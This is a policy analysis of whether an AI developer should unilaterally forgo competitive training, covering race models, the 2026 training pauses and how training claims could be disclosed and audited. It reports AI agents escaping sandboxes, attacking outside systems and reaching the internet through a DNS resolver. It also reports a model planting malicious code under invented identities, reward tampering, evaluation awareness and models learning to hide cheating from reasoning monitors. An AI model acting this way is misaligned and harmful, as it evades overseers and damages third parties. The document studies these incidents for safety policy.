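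Each of $n$ teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of precautions $q$ between 0 (none) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus precautions wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability $1-q$. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and $1-e$ if another team wins safely, where $e$ is the teams' enmity. At $e=0$ they don't care who wins, and at $e=1$ a rival's safe win is as bad for them as a disaster.

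Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium of this race. Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its precautions by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth $qe$, so the expected gain is $\varepsilon qe/\mu$. But the team would have won anyway with probability $1/n$, and in those cases the cut only makes a disaster more likely, so the expected loss is $\varepsilon/n$. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives

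$$q = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

with a maximum of 1. Extra teams reduce precautions because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by taking a risk.

The paper solves two other cases in the same way. In one, each team knows only its own capability $x$. In the other, each team also knows its rivals' capabilities, and the winner's precautions depend on its lead $L$ over the runner-up. The table gives the chance of disaster implied by the paper's formulas when $\mu=2$, which means that capability can vary twice as much as precautions.

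| What each team knows | Winner's precautions (at most 1) | Two teams, $e=1$ | Five teams, $e=1$ | Five teams, $e=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | $\mu/(en)$ | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only its own | $x/(en-e+1)$ | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's | $L/e$ | 42% | 67% | 45% |

Lower enmity always makes the race safer. So does a larger $\mu$, because a team gains less by cutting corners when capability matters more. More teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. The winner among many teams is then likely to be very capable, and very capable teams don't need to take risks.

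Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that, in their model, risk is always lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. This is because a leader that knows a rival is just behind has to give up most of its precautions to stay ahead. Whether it is riskier for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the model's other parameters.

Armstrong and colleagues did not consider a team that commits to extra precautions before the others choose, as an abstaining developer would, but their model can be used to calculate the effect. In one case, two teams know each other's capabilities, with enmity 1 and a lead of 0.2. Without a commitment, the leader takes precautions of 0.2, and the risk of disaster is 80%. If the leader commits to 0.3, the runner-up can win with precautions just below 0.1, so the risk rises to 90%. If the leader commits to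 0.5, the runner-up can win with precautions just below 0.3, so the risk falls to 70%.

In this example, unilateral restraint lowers the risk only if the leader's precautions exceed 0.4, which is twice its lead. If the leader takes only slightly more care, the rival can win only by taking almost no precautions, whereas a much more careful leader lets the rival win while being careful too. Abstaining therefore helps only if rivals choose to take that extra care, which Anthropic's argument about the weakest protections gives reason to doubt. A leader with a big enough lead can take more care and still finish first, so it doesn't face this problem.

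### Rivals that can watch and respond

One objection to this model, from *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the paper, is that teams need some safety just to make an AI that works. For example, a company cannot sell a coding agent that ignores instructions, so developers have commercial reasons to fix some problems even in a fierce race. The objection is weaker for competitive training, because a model that has learned to bluff may work very well.

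Several later papers change who suffers from a disaster or what losing the race means. In *To regulate or not* (2019), the risk falls mainly on the developer that takes it, which gives each developer more reason to be careful. Its main results held when the harm also spread to others. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) starts from Armstrong and colleagues' case in which everyone knows everyone's capabilities, and studies promises to share extraordinary profits. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a front-runner and a laggard that each choose between racing and a moratorium, and describes conditions in which self-interest could lead countries to choose the moratorium.

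A larger change is to let developers respond to one another over time. In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms keep advancing until each decides to stop for good. Once one firm has stopped, advancing past a certain level of technology is not worth the risk for the other. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes past that level, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and stop too.

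If a firm learns only slowly that its rival has stopped, stopping first can mean losing ground for too long before the rival responds, so both firms may race until disaster strikes. In a version of the model where each firm suspects its rival may be a type that never stops, low enough trust makes disaster certain.

Armstrong and colleagues find that knowing how capable a close rival is can push a team to cut precautions, while Fudenberg and Koh find that seeing that a rival has held back can make it safe to do the same. These findings are compatible because they concern different facts about the rival. Together they suggest that an abstaining developer should make its training rule easy to check, but that telling rivals exactly how capable its unreleased models are would do little for safety.

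Whether rivals copy an abstainer also depends on the size of the danger. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms that can speed up or slow down at any time always race when the risk is low, may either race or hold back when it is moderate, and hold back when it is high. Rivals that consider competitive training harmless would therefore have little reason to copy an abstainer, however visible its restraint. Publishing evidence of harm may encourage more imitation than abstaining does. Holding back is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

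Evidence on how people behave in such races is limited. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people play a simplified race in which unsafe development was faster but risked a loss. Players' attitudes to risk did not significantly predict unsafe choices once their position and earlier events in the game were taken into account, but players did respond to rivals and to falling behind. If companies behave like this, an abstainer may feel strong pressure to break its rule once it falls behind, while rivals that have moved ahead may feel less pressure to take risks. However, the players had no investors or safety teams, so we can infer little from this result about the size of either effect.

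### Giving up one technique is not a pause

Most of the arguments above concern a developer that stops improving its models. An abstaining developer keeps improving them by other means, so its only loss is the alignment tax. It can still study leading models, earn money from them and take part in discussions about regulation. Anthropic's worry about losing the ability to do safety research applies much less to a company that is one month behind than to one that has stopped for a year.

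Abstaining also has a smaller benefit than pausing. A pause avoids all the risk of training a stronger model for as long as it lasts, while abstaining avoids only the extra risk of one method over its substitute. Whether abstaining is worthwhile depends on how that benefit compares with the advantage given up. Giving up a method that adds almost no risk but gives a large commercial advantage could raise total risk, even though it is a much milder step than a pause.

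A leader can also pause for longer than its lead in months before followers catch up, because they learn from it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind, with 81% of the follower's initial progress coming from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy and takes 12 months to catch up. In the model, a leader that pauses alone for those 12 months cuts the global risk of catastrophe from 80% to 29%, compared with 27% if both countries pause.

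Those figures depend on the strong assumption that the danger from both countries ends when either one finishes. Gan also found that some domestic safety rules lowered the leader's risk but raised the global risk, because they slowed the leader late in the race and let the follower catch up when models were most dangerous. A lasting capability loss from abstaining could have a similar effect if it grew as models improved. A developer whose closest rival is a few weeks behind also has much less room to slow down than a country with a six-month lead.

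Getting rivals to copy a developer that forgoes competitive training could be easier or harder than getting them to copy a pause. They would give up less, so they may be more willing. But rivals can notice a pause because new models stop appearing, while they cannot tell from outside whether a model trained against a copy of itself. Unless the developer shows what it did, even a rival willing to follow has little reason to believe that it abstained.

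Abstaining is also easier to reverse. A developer that loses more capability than it expected can add competitive training to its next model. This limits the harm if the developer has misjudged displacement, but it weakens the signal to rivals, who know the developer can easily change its mind.

### How much of the calculation is guesswork

Experiments can narrow down only some of the inputs. The ablation measures how much capability a developer would lose, which gives a starting point for $s$, but nobody has measured how many users or how much political influence a developer would lose from a month's delay. The honesty tests measure changes in lying and cheating. Turning those changes into $d$, a change in the probability of catastrophe, requires guessing how often such behaviour would lead to one.

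The other inputs are even harder to estimate. A developer can look up its share of revenue, but its influence over the outcome also depends on its research, its access to governments and how capable its unreleased models are. There is no agreed way to estimate $a$ or $b$. $m$ depends on decisions rivals have not yet made, and is zero if they don't use competitive training in the first place.

The next table shows how much these guesses affect the most influence that a developer with a 30% share could lose before abstaining raised total risk. The figures apply if no rival imitates the developer and a single developer's models determine the outcome.

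| Cut in own risk ($d$) | Rivals 1 point riskier | Rivals 5 points riskier | Rivals 10 points riskier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 2.7 points | 0.6 points | 0.3 points |
| 1 point | 15 points | 5 points | 2.7 points |
| 3 points | 22.5 points | 11.3 points | 6.9 points |

All of these values are plausible, and the break-even loss varies across them by a factor of 75. A developer that expects to lose 2.5 points of influence should abstain in seven of the nine cases. If it thinks competitive training adds only a tenth of a point of risk, it should abstain only if its rivals are almost as careful as it is.

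A developer is likely to be biased about $b-a$, the difference between its rivals' risk and its own, because it knows its own precautions well and may assume that others do less. Imagine two developers with equal influence, each with a true risk of 10% that abstaining would cut to 9%. Each believes the other's risk is 15% and expects to lose a fifth of its influence if it abstains. Each calculates that abstaining would lower total risk only if it lost less than a sixth of its influence, so both keep using competitive training. Because their true risks are equal, either one could have lowered total risk by abstaining, even if the other did not. A developer should therefore ask outsiders who have seen several companies' safety work to estimate $b-a$, and repeat the calculation with their figure.

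## What the 2026 training pauses show about acting alone

The figures given so far for displacement and imitation were invented. They can be roughly checked against events in the summer of 2026, when the two leading American developers each stopped part of their training for a few weeks. OpenAI announced its pause on August 18, and Anthropic disclosed one on August 31.

### OpenAI's two pauses

On July 20, OpenAI discovered that agents it was testing had broken out of their sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and were attacking Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI paused training for two weeks in late July (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*).

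According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the two-week pause covered RL on its latest models intended for release. Right after the attack, the company had also stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a restricted way to run code, then decided case by case which other work could resume.

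Some work was still on hold on August 18, including OpenAI's largest planned RL run and many jobs involving Astra, a model that OpenAI had decided on August 7 might be critically dangerous in cyberattacks. Smaller training runs and product work continued. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 16 days after the announcement. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that OpenAI had built the model with its largest training run to date. The run still on hold in August was presumably for a later model.

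The new controls failed on September 20, when an agent that was supposed to have no internet access found it could reach a DNS resolver, the service that turns web addresses into numerical ones, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI announced a second pause on September 25, and this time it stopped its most capable models from running at all. It resumed RL on October 1 with internet access barred, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

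### Whether Anthropic followed OpenAI

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused "higher-risk" RL environments on unreleased models for several weeks. Anthropic also paused outside cybersecurity tests of those models and briefly paused its own. By August 31 most RL had resumed, but some high-risk environments remained paused pending a manual review or better monitoring.

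The order of the announcements makes it look as though Anthropic copied OpenAI. On August 14, Anthropic still maintained that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described the two companies as publicly diverging. Two weeks later, Anthropic revealed that it had paused too.

Anthropic's pause of several weeks must have started before OpenAI announced its own, since only 13 days separated the two companies' announcements and most of Anthropic's RL had resumed by the second. If the pause lasted three weeks, it began by August 10, and Anthropic had already stopped some training when it said no pause was needed. The pause and the statement are compatible, because halting some environments is a much smaller step than halting a model. But a rival who relied on Anthropic's public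 statements would have concluded that it was not slowing down at all.

Anthropic attributes its pause to incidents involving its own models. On July 30 it reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems because an outside tester had mistakenly left internet access open. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards. On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions online during a test. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* describes one run in which an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it.

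OpenAI influenced Anthropic mainly by admitting what had gone wrong. Anthropic states that OpenAI's disclosure of the sandbox escape prompted the investigation in July, and that it showed the need to strengthen the sandbox itself. This fits the earlier suggestion that publishing evidence of harm may encourage more imitation than forgoing training does. Some in the industry instead credited the Pacing the Frontier letter, which staff at several companies had signed in July.

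In the earlier model, $m$ measures how far rivals reduce their risk *because* one developer did. Two companies alarmed by similar accidents will both slow down even if $m$ is zero. A source quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) said the Hugging Face attack had started a broader change in thinking across the labs. The summer's events are therefore weak evidence that a rival would copy a developer that gave up competitive training.

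Anthropic had also restrained itself earlier, in April, when it froze all changes to the RL environments used for its production models. The freeze lasted about a month and came after new environments began arriving faster than the company could check them. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. No rival had announced a pause yet, so Anthropic was evidently willing to accept some delay without waiting for others.

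### What the other developers did

On September 2, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, described Anthropic as the second of the leading labs to reveal a pause. Google, Meta, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers had not announced one, although any of them could have slowed down without saying so. Meta had a reason to slow down, since it had reported similar sandbox escapes.

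In the week of Astra's launch, Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced updates to their leading models. These launches don't show that anyone sped up to take advantage of OpenAI's pause, because companies start work on a model long before releasing it. Any extra effort in August would appear in later models.

Rivals did move closer to OpenAI and Anthropic in their public statements. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that on September 12 the four biggest labs endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another. Endorsing a slower pace requires a lab to give up much less than stopping a training run does. The endorsements also carried a legal risk. By September 21, an antitrust lawsuit had accused the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps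 News, 2026). A rival may now hesitate to be seen copying another company's restraint.

### What the pauses cost

OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had involved "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no total. Experts told *Fortune* that OpenAI had probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing to investigate the attack. Neither statement gives a separate cost for stopping training for two weeks.

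The new monitoring may eventually take up more of OpenAI's capacity than the pause did. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored, which is the computing power used to run models rather than update them. If monitored inference took 40 of every 100 units of a developer's computing power, monitoring would take another 8 units every year. A two-week pause takes up about 4% of one year, and OpenAI's covered only part of its training. Giving up competitive training is also a recurring loss, which the developer accepts again with each new model.

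No public data show that either company lost customers because of its pause. It is also hard to say how much the pause delayed Astra, because OpenAI had not announced a release date beforehand.

Gan's formula, used earlier to convert months of delay into influence, predicts an effect too small to detect. A developer with 30% of the influence would drop to about 29.3% if it fell two weeks behind. Ordinary changes in market share could hide even twice that loss. The pauses are therefore consistent with the earlier estimate of displacement, but they are only weak evidence for it.

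Pausing may also have helped OpenAI keep its staff. Several senior people had recently left, including the head of safety systems, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more OpenAI researchers would have left without a pause. The earlier model includes only the influence a developer loses by holding back, so if Freedman is right, it overstates the net loss.

A pause is a weaker signal if the company had other reasons to stop. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) listed reasons that cynics might suggest, such as cutting runaway spending before a stock market listing or running out of computing power. OpenAI's report of great cost suggests otherwise, but without figures a rival has little reason to believe it.

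### How abstaining would differ

These pauses lasted weeks, but a developer that gives up competitive training does so for as long as its rule lasts. A small capability loss repeated with every model could have effects that no two-week pause would reveal. Even people who want a much longer slowdown doubt that one country could manage it alone. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement.

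OpenAI and Anthropic also slowed down at nearly the same time, so customers frustrated by delays at one could not avoid them by switching to the other, and neither company had an easy chance to overtake the other. A developer that abstained alone would be competing with a closest rival still training at full speed, so it could lose more influence than either company did that summer.

Both companies were also reacting to embarrassing accidents, and each had to fix its security whatever its rivals did. Competitive training has caused no comparable public accident. A developer that gave it up would be acting on an argument and some small experiments, which rivals would find easier to ignore than an accident.

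Anthropic's latest delay is a better comparison because it did not follow an accident. On November 30, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model for research to make later models more capable. OpenAI's leaders published an essay the same day that proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. By early December, it was too soon to tell whether any other developer would also delay training.

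*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. By Gan's formula, a developer with 30% of the influence would lose about 2.1 points if its next model came out six weeks late, less than half the five-point break-even loss in the earlier example. If influence were twice as sensitive to delay, the developer would lose about 4.2 points, which is close to break-even.

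None of these pauses concerned competitive training. Anthropic was worried about RL environments in which a model can earn rewards by cheating. To test the danger, it trained a model on 80 such environments from its real training. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. Before this training, the model did not misbehave as much. Anthropic did not report training a copy by the same amount on environments without this flaw, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the cheating from the effect of the extra training.

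Still, Anthropic's approach resembles abstention more than a full stop does. It withdrew the environments it considered risky and kept training on the rest. During the April freeze, it had flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for faults and reinstated them only after repairs. A developer that gave up competitive training would have to sort its environments in the same way, looking for rewards that depend on another party's failure. Anthropic's experience suggests this is practical but error-prone. Its reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms and left flawed environments in use.

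### Adler's criticism

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan the slowdowns were a good first step. But he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". He also thought companies still lacked serious controls to prevent such incidents and should use the extra time to build them.

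The companies' policies support his complaint about predictability. OpenAI's safety framework, its published policy on which risks it tracks and how it will respond, had committed it to pausing development if a model reached the critical level for cybersecurity. When Astra appeared to reach that level, OpenAI was already rewriting the policy. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control, but it weakened that promise in February, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A rival could not have predicted from either policy when the company would pause or for how long.

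Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, took a more favourable view. She argued that pacing should mean giving a company enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, not imposing a fixed delay. A company can meet both her point and Adler's by publishing in advance what will make it stop and what it must show before it restarts. OpenAI did half of this in September, when it promised to stay paused until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had attacked its own system again to look for others. In October, three weeks after training had resumed, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities.

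Outsiders had even less chance of checking the summer pauses. Shepp News reported that OpenAI did not reply to questions about when its slowdown had begun, and Anthropic gave no start or end date for its own. Both companies announced their pauses only after most of the affected training had restarted, so a rival that wanted to pause with them could not have done so.

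## Disclosing the training and checking the claim

Rivals, customers and regulators can respond to a developer's decision to forgo competitive training only if they know about it and have some reason to believe the claim. They would probably look first at the system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its training, tests and safeguards.

### What system cards reveal

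OpenAI covers RL in one paragraph of the training section of the GPT-6 Astra card. It says that its models learn to think before they answer, try different strategies and recognize their mistakes, but it doesn't describe the tasks or what earned a reward.

The training section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 doesn't mention RL. It refers only to "rigorous post-training and fine-tuning" meant to make the model follow Claude's constitution, the company's published statement of how it wants the model to behave. The matching sentence in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview is nearly identical, with "substantial" in place of "rigorous".

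| Card | Training after pretraining, as the training section describes it | Related material elsewhere in the card |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | RL that teaches the model to reason | Training against an automated red-teaming agent; how often the model reasoned about its own grading during training |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Post-training and fine-tuning towards the constitution | A review of training data; tests of agents working together |
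| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Post-training and fine-tuning towards the constitution | Monitoring of behaviour during training; analysis of the model's internal activity during RL |

None of these training sections mentions opponents, self-play or multi-agent training, but a developer could have written them whether it used such methods heavily or not at all. The tests don't show whether it used them either, since a model can work well in a team without having trained in one.

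Details about training tend to appear where they help to explain a result. OpenAI mentions its red-teaming agent in the chapter on robustness, to account for Astra's resistance to attack. It also says there that half the prompts in one set of tests came from an attacker that had produced no training data, which implies that other attackers had. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, likewise refers readers to the model's card for "safety results".

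Developers can be specific about training. In its card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic disclosed that around half of its environments for teaching computer use either rewarded hacking or made it possible, and that it had temporarily removed them. Anthropic could also count the environments that include an opponent. The Chinese company DeepSeek went further in its 2025 paper on R1, which gave the formula for the RL update and the rules for the rewards. But DeepSeek had less to protect, because it also gave away the model itself.

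### Why developers withhold detail

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on the dangers of its models. Its policy allows it to redact these reports to comply with the law or to protect intellectual property, public safety or privacy. The policy lists "training methodologies" under intellectual property. Anthropic promises to disclose that each redaction exists and aims to give a brief reason for it.

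That promise would not help much with competitive training. It applies to Risk Reports, not system cards, and it covers only text that somebody wrote and then removed. If nobody writes about opponents, Anthropic has no redaction to disclose.

A recent outside assessment illustrates the commercial reason for secrecy. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for over 11 weeks, held about 15 interviews, reviewed internal data and took no payment.

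METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR's staff could share their broadest conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic told them it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

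A public statement can be literally true and still leave out something important. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August Risk Report. Anthropic publicly acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. Its central estimate in the private version was just below double. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be more than double. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the private indicators.

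The difference mattered because a doubling has consequences under Anthropic's policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but suggested that the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A developer that wrote "we make no significant use of competitive training" could leave readers equally unsure how close its use came to being significant, and they would learn much more from a number.

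Redactions are not always this heavy. Anthropic removed five passages from the public version of the February 2026 Risk Report, which METR reviewed. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, apart from what the report noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Rivals would probably gain more from learning how a company speeds up its research than from learning how well it controls its agents.

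Disclosing abstention should reveal fairly little, because a developer that reports *not* using a method doesn't tell its rivals how to use it. Describing the substitute training would reveal more, and so would publishing the results of the ablation. Publishing a small loss of capability would encourage rivals to give up the method too, but publishing a large one would show them that the method is worth using. A developer might therefore publish the result only if the loss was small, and rivals who knew this would discount it. To be believed, the developer would have to promise, before running the ablation, to publish whatever it found.

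### What the law requires

European law comes closest to requiring disclosure. The EU AI Act makes developers of general-purpose models keep technical documentation on their training methods, including what they optimize the model for, and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, includes a form for this documentation. Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter also send the AI Office a report on each of their most capable models, with a high-level description of how they trained it. An honest description of a model trained by self-play should mention self-play, but the public would not normally see the description.

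The Act also requires a public summary of training data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) discloses types and quantities of training data. Such a summary has no obvious place to report a reward for beating an opponent, because the reward is not a dataset.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and release a report with each new frontier model. The report must cover matters such as intended uses and risk assessments, but need not say how the developer trained the model. The law also forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks, so a developer that put its abstention rule in its framework would risk a penalty if it broke the rule and claimed otherwise. It could redact trade secrets, but would have to describe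 and justify the redactions as far as it safely could and keep the unredacted text for five years, so an investigator could later ask for it.

How binding the rule is may depend on which document the developer puts it in. Anthropic covers its duties under SB 53 and the EU Code in a separate compliance framework, so a promise that appeared only in its Responsible Scaling Policy might not have the same legal force. The policy does create a weaker duty. If a Risk Report describes a safeguard, Anthropic commits to either keep to that description or track and report noteworthy changes.

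New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), the act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Breaking an abstention rule would count as a critical safety incident only if it led to serious harm.

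Illinois's SB 315 may be more useful. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), described it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. If a developer wrote abstention into its framework, an auditor might be able to check it.

### A rule developers already report on

Some developers have already promised not to use a certain kind of reward. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors read it for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that penalizing a model for writing about its plans to cheat could teach it to keep cheating without mentioning them. Several developers therefore try not to reward or penalize the reasoning itself. As with abstention, outsiders can't tell from using the finished model whether a developer followed this rule.

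Not every developer avoids putting training pressure on a model's reasoning. DeepSeek disclosed in the R1 paper that it had rewarded the model for keeping its reasoning in one language. This pressure was mild, and because DeepSeek reported it, other researchers could take it into account.

In the Astra card, OpenAI writes that it is "fairly confident" that Astra's training involved no "significant direct" grading of its reasoning. This wording does not rule out small amounts of direct grading, or rewards on the final answer, which can also shape the reasoning. These qualifications are reasonable, but a reader would learn more from the share of training episodes in which a grader could see the reasoning.

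Anthropic gave such a figure in April 2026, when it disclosed that a technical error had let the code that calculates rewards see the model's reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's RL episodes. The same error had affected two earlier models. A developer can thus unintentionally break its own rule for several models in a row, so a disclosure about competitive training needs a place to report such lapses.

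A developer can follow a training rule and still not get the result the rule is meant to protect. Astra became much better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which could make the reasoning less useful to monitors. In one set of tests, it followed instructions about the form or content of medium-length reasoning 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This ability grew during RL, and OpenAI is still investigating why. A developer that avoids competitive training could similarly end up with a dishonest model for some other reason, so it should report both how it trained the model and how the model behaves.

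### A disclosure form

The form below applies to the third clause proposed earlier, which bans rewarding a general-purpose model for another party's failure but permits a separate, unreleased attacker. The answers are for Alder, an invented model whose developer used 4 million GPU-hours on RL.

| Item | What to report | Answer for Alder |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The model, its earlier versions and any model whose output it learned to imitate | Alder, four earlier versions and two teacher models |
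| Opponent types | Copies, other models or simulated people | One separate attacker, never released; one simulated seller, by mistake |
| Payoff structure | Who gains when another party fails | The attacker gains if Alder obeys a hidden instruction; Alder gains by resisting and finishing its task; teams of agents share one reward |
| Share of RL compute | Separate figures for forbidden contests, permitted attackers and cooperative training | 0.02%, 3% and 6% |
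| Skills trained | What a model had to do to earn the reward | Alder: resist hidden instructions, divide up programming work and, by mistake, bargain. Attacker: write hidden instructions |
| Behavioural results | Rates of lying, cheating and seeking unneeded access, and how often the model suspected a test | Lied in 6.0% of 5,000 conversations where a lie would help; cheated on 2% of impossible tasks; sought unneeded access in 1% of tests; voiced suspicion in 12% of all tests |
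| Exceptions | Permitted training that a reader might mistake for a breach | The attacker; records of chess games in pretraining text |
| Lapses | What happened, how much training it affected and what the developer did | A purchased bargaining environment ran for 800 GPU-hours; the developer removed it and repeated the honesty tests |
| Checks | Who examined which records | An outside reviewer read the reward code for every environment and a sample of logs |

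The disclosure has to cover the teacher models. Otherwise, the developer could truthfully report that Alder had never competed, even if Alder had learned by imitating a teacher trained to win.

Alder's lapse is a borderline case. The environment rewarded Alder for the share of the surplus it won when haggling with a simulated seller. Both sides gained from a deal, but every extra pound for Alder came from the seller, so the developer counted the training as a breach. Another developer might reasonably decide otherwise, and listing the case lets readers see how this developer interprets its rule.

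Reporting a lapse as a share of compute can make it look less important than it was. Li and colleagues needed about 760 GPU-hours for an average self-play run in GameSmith, slightly less than Alder's lapse used, which was enough to change the scores of small models. The same computing time would allow far fewer updates to a model the size of Alder, so the effect would probably be smaller, but the developer can't show this from the percentage alone. It would have to compare versions of Alder saved before and after the lapse.

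The line on suspected tests is there because a model may behave better when it thinks someone is testing it. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra voiced awareness of being evaluated in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting. According to OpenAI, Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, given this awareness and the short testing period.

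If exact shares are commercially sensitive, the developer could publish ranges (such as none, below 1%, 1% to 10%, and above 10%) and give a reviewer the exact figures. "None" would have to mean zero, and the developer should fill in every line. It should also date the form and publicly correct any mistakes it finds. OpenAI did this with the Astra card, adding six entries to its change log in the four weeks after release.

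### Ranking the checks

A completed form is still only the developer's word. The table ranks ways of checking it from weakest to strongest.

| Check | What it adds | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | A public claim that others can later prove false | Lies and honest errors |
| Outside tests of the released model | An independent measure of lying and other harm | How the developer trained the model |
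| Reports from staff | Knowledge of what happened inside | Work that those staff can't see or are afraid to discuss |
| External review of unredacted records | A judgement by someone who has read what the public can't | Anything the developer left out of the records |
| Audit of training logs and reward code | A comparison of the claim with what actually ran | Runs outside the logged systems and contests the auditor fails to recognize |

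Outside tests rank low as a way to check the claim because a model's skill at a game is weak evidence of how it learned to play. In GameSmith, self-play only slightly raised the share of unfamiliar games a model won, so an outsider who saw just its win rate could not tell whether it had trained by self-play.

Staff are better placed to notice a breach. Anthropic shares its unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, accepts anonymous reports that it has broken its policy, and promises to protect the people who make them. An abstaining developer could set up the same channels and let most of its technical staff read the list of training environments. But a reward may look harmless to people who don't know how another team uses it.

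External review has the best-developed precedents. METR read both the redacted and unredacted drafts for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and obtained further evidence in writing and in conversation. It expected verification to become more important and warned that its practices would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review. METR (2026) later reviewed an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and discussed Anthropic's redactions in the same document. A reviewer who has both versions can tell whether the redactions make the public one misleading.

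A reviewer can also question the developer directly. When METR evaluated GPT-5, it used an "assurance checklist" of points it wanted OpenAI to confirm. Lucas Sato later explained in an online discussion that the redacted parts of METR's report included details of this checklist, but that no redaction had affected the report's conclusions. The central question on a checklist for abstention would be whether any training environment had rewarded the released model, or a model it imitated, for another party's failure. The reviewer could publish the answer without revealing trade secrets.

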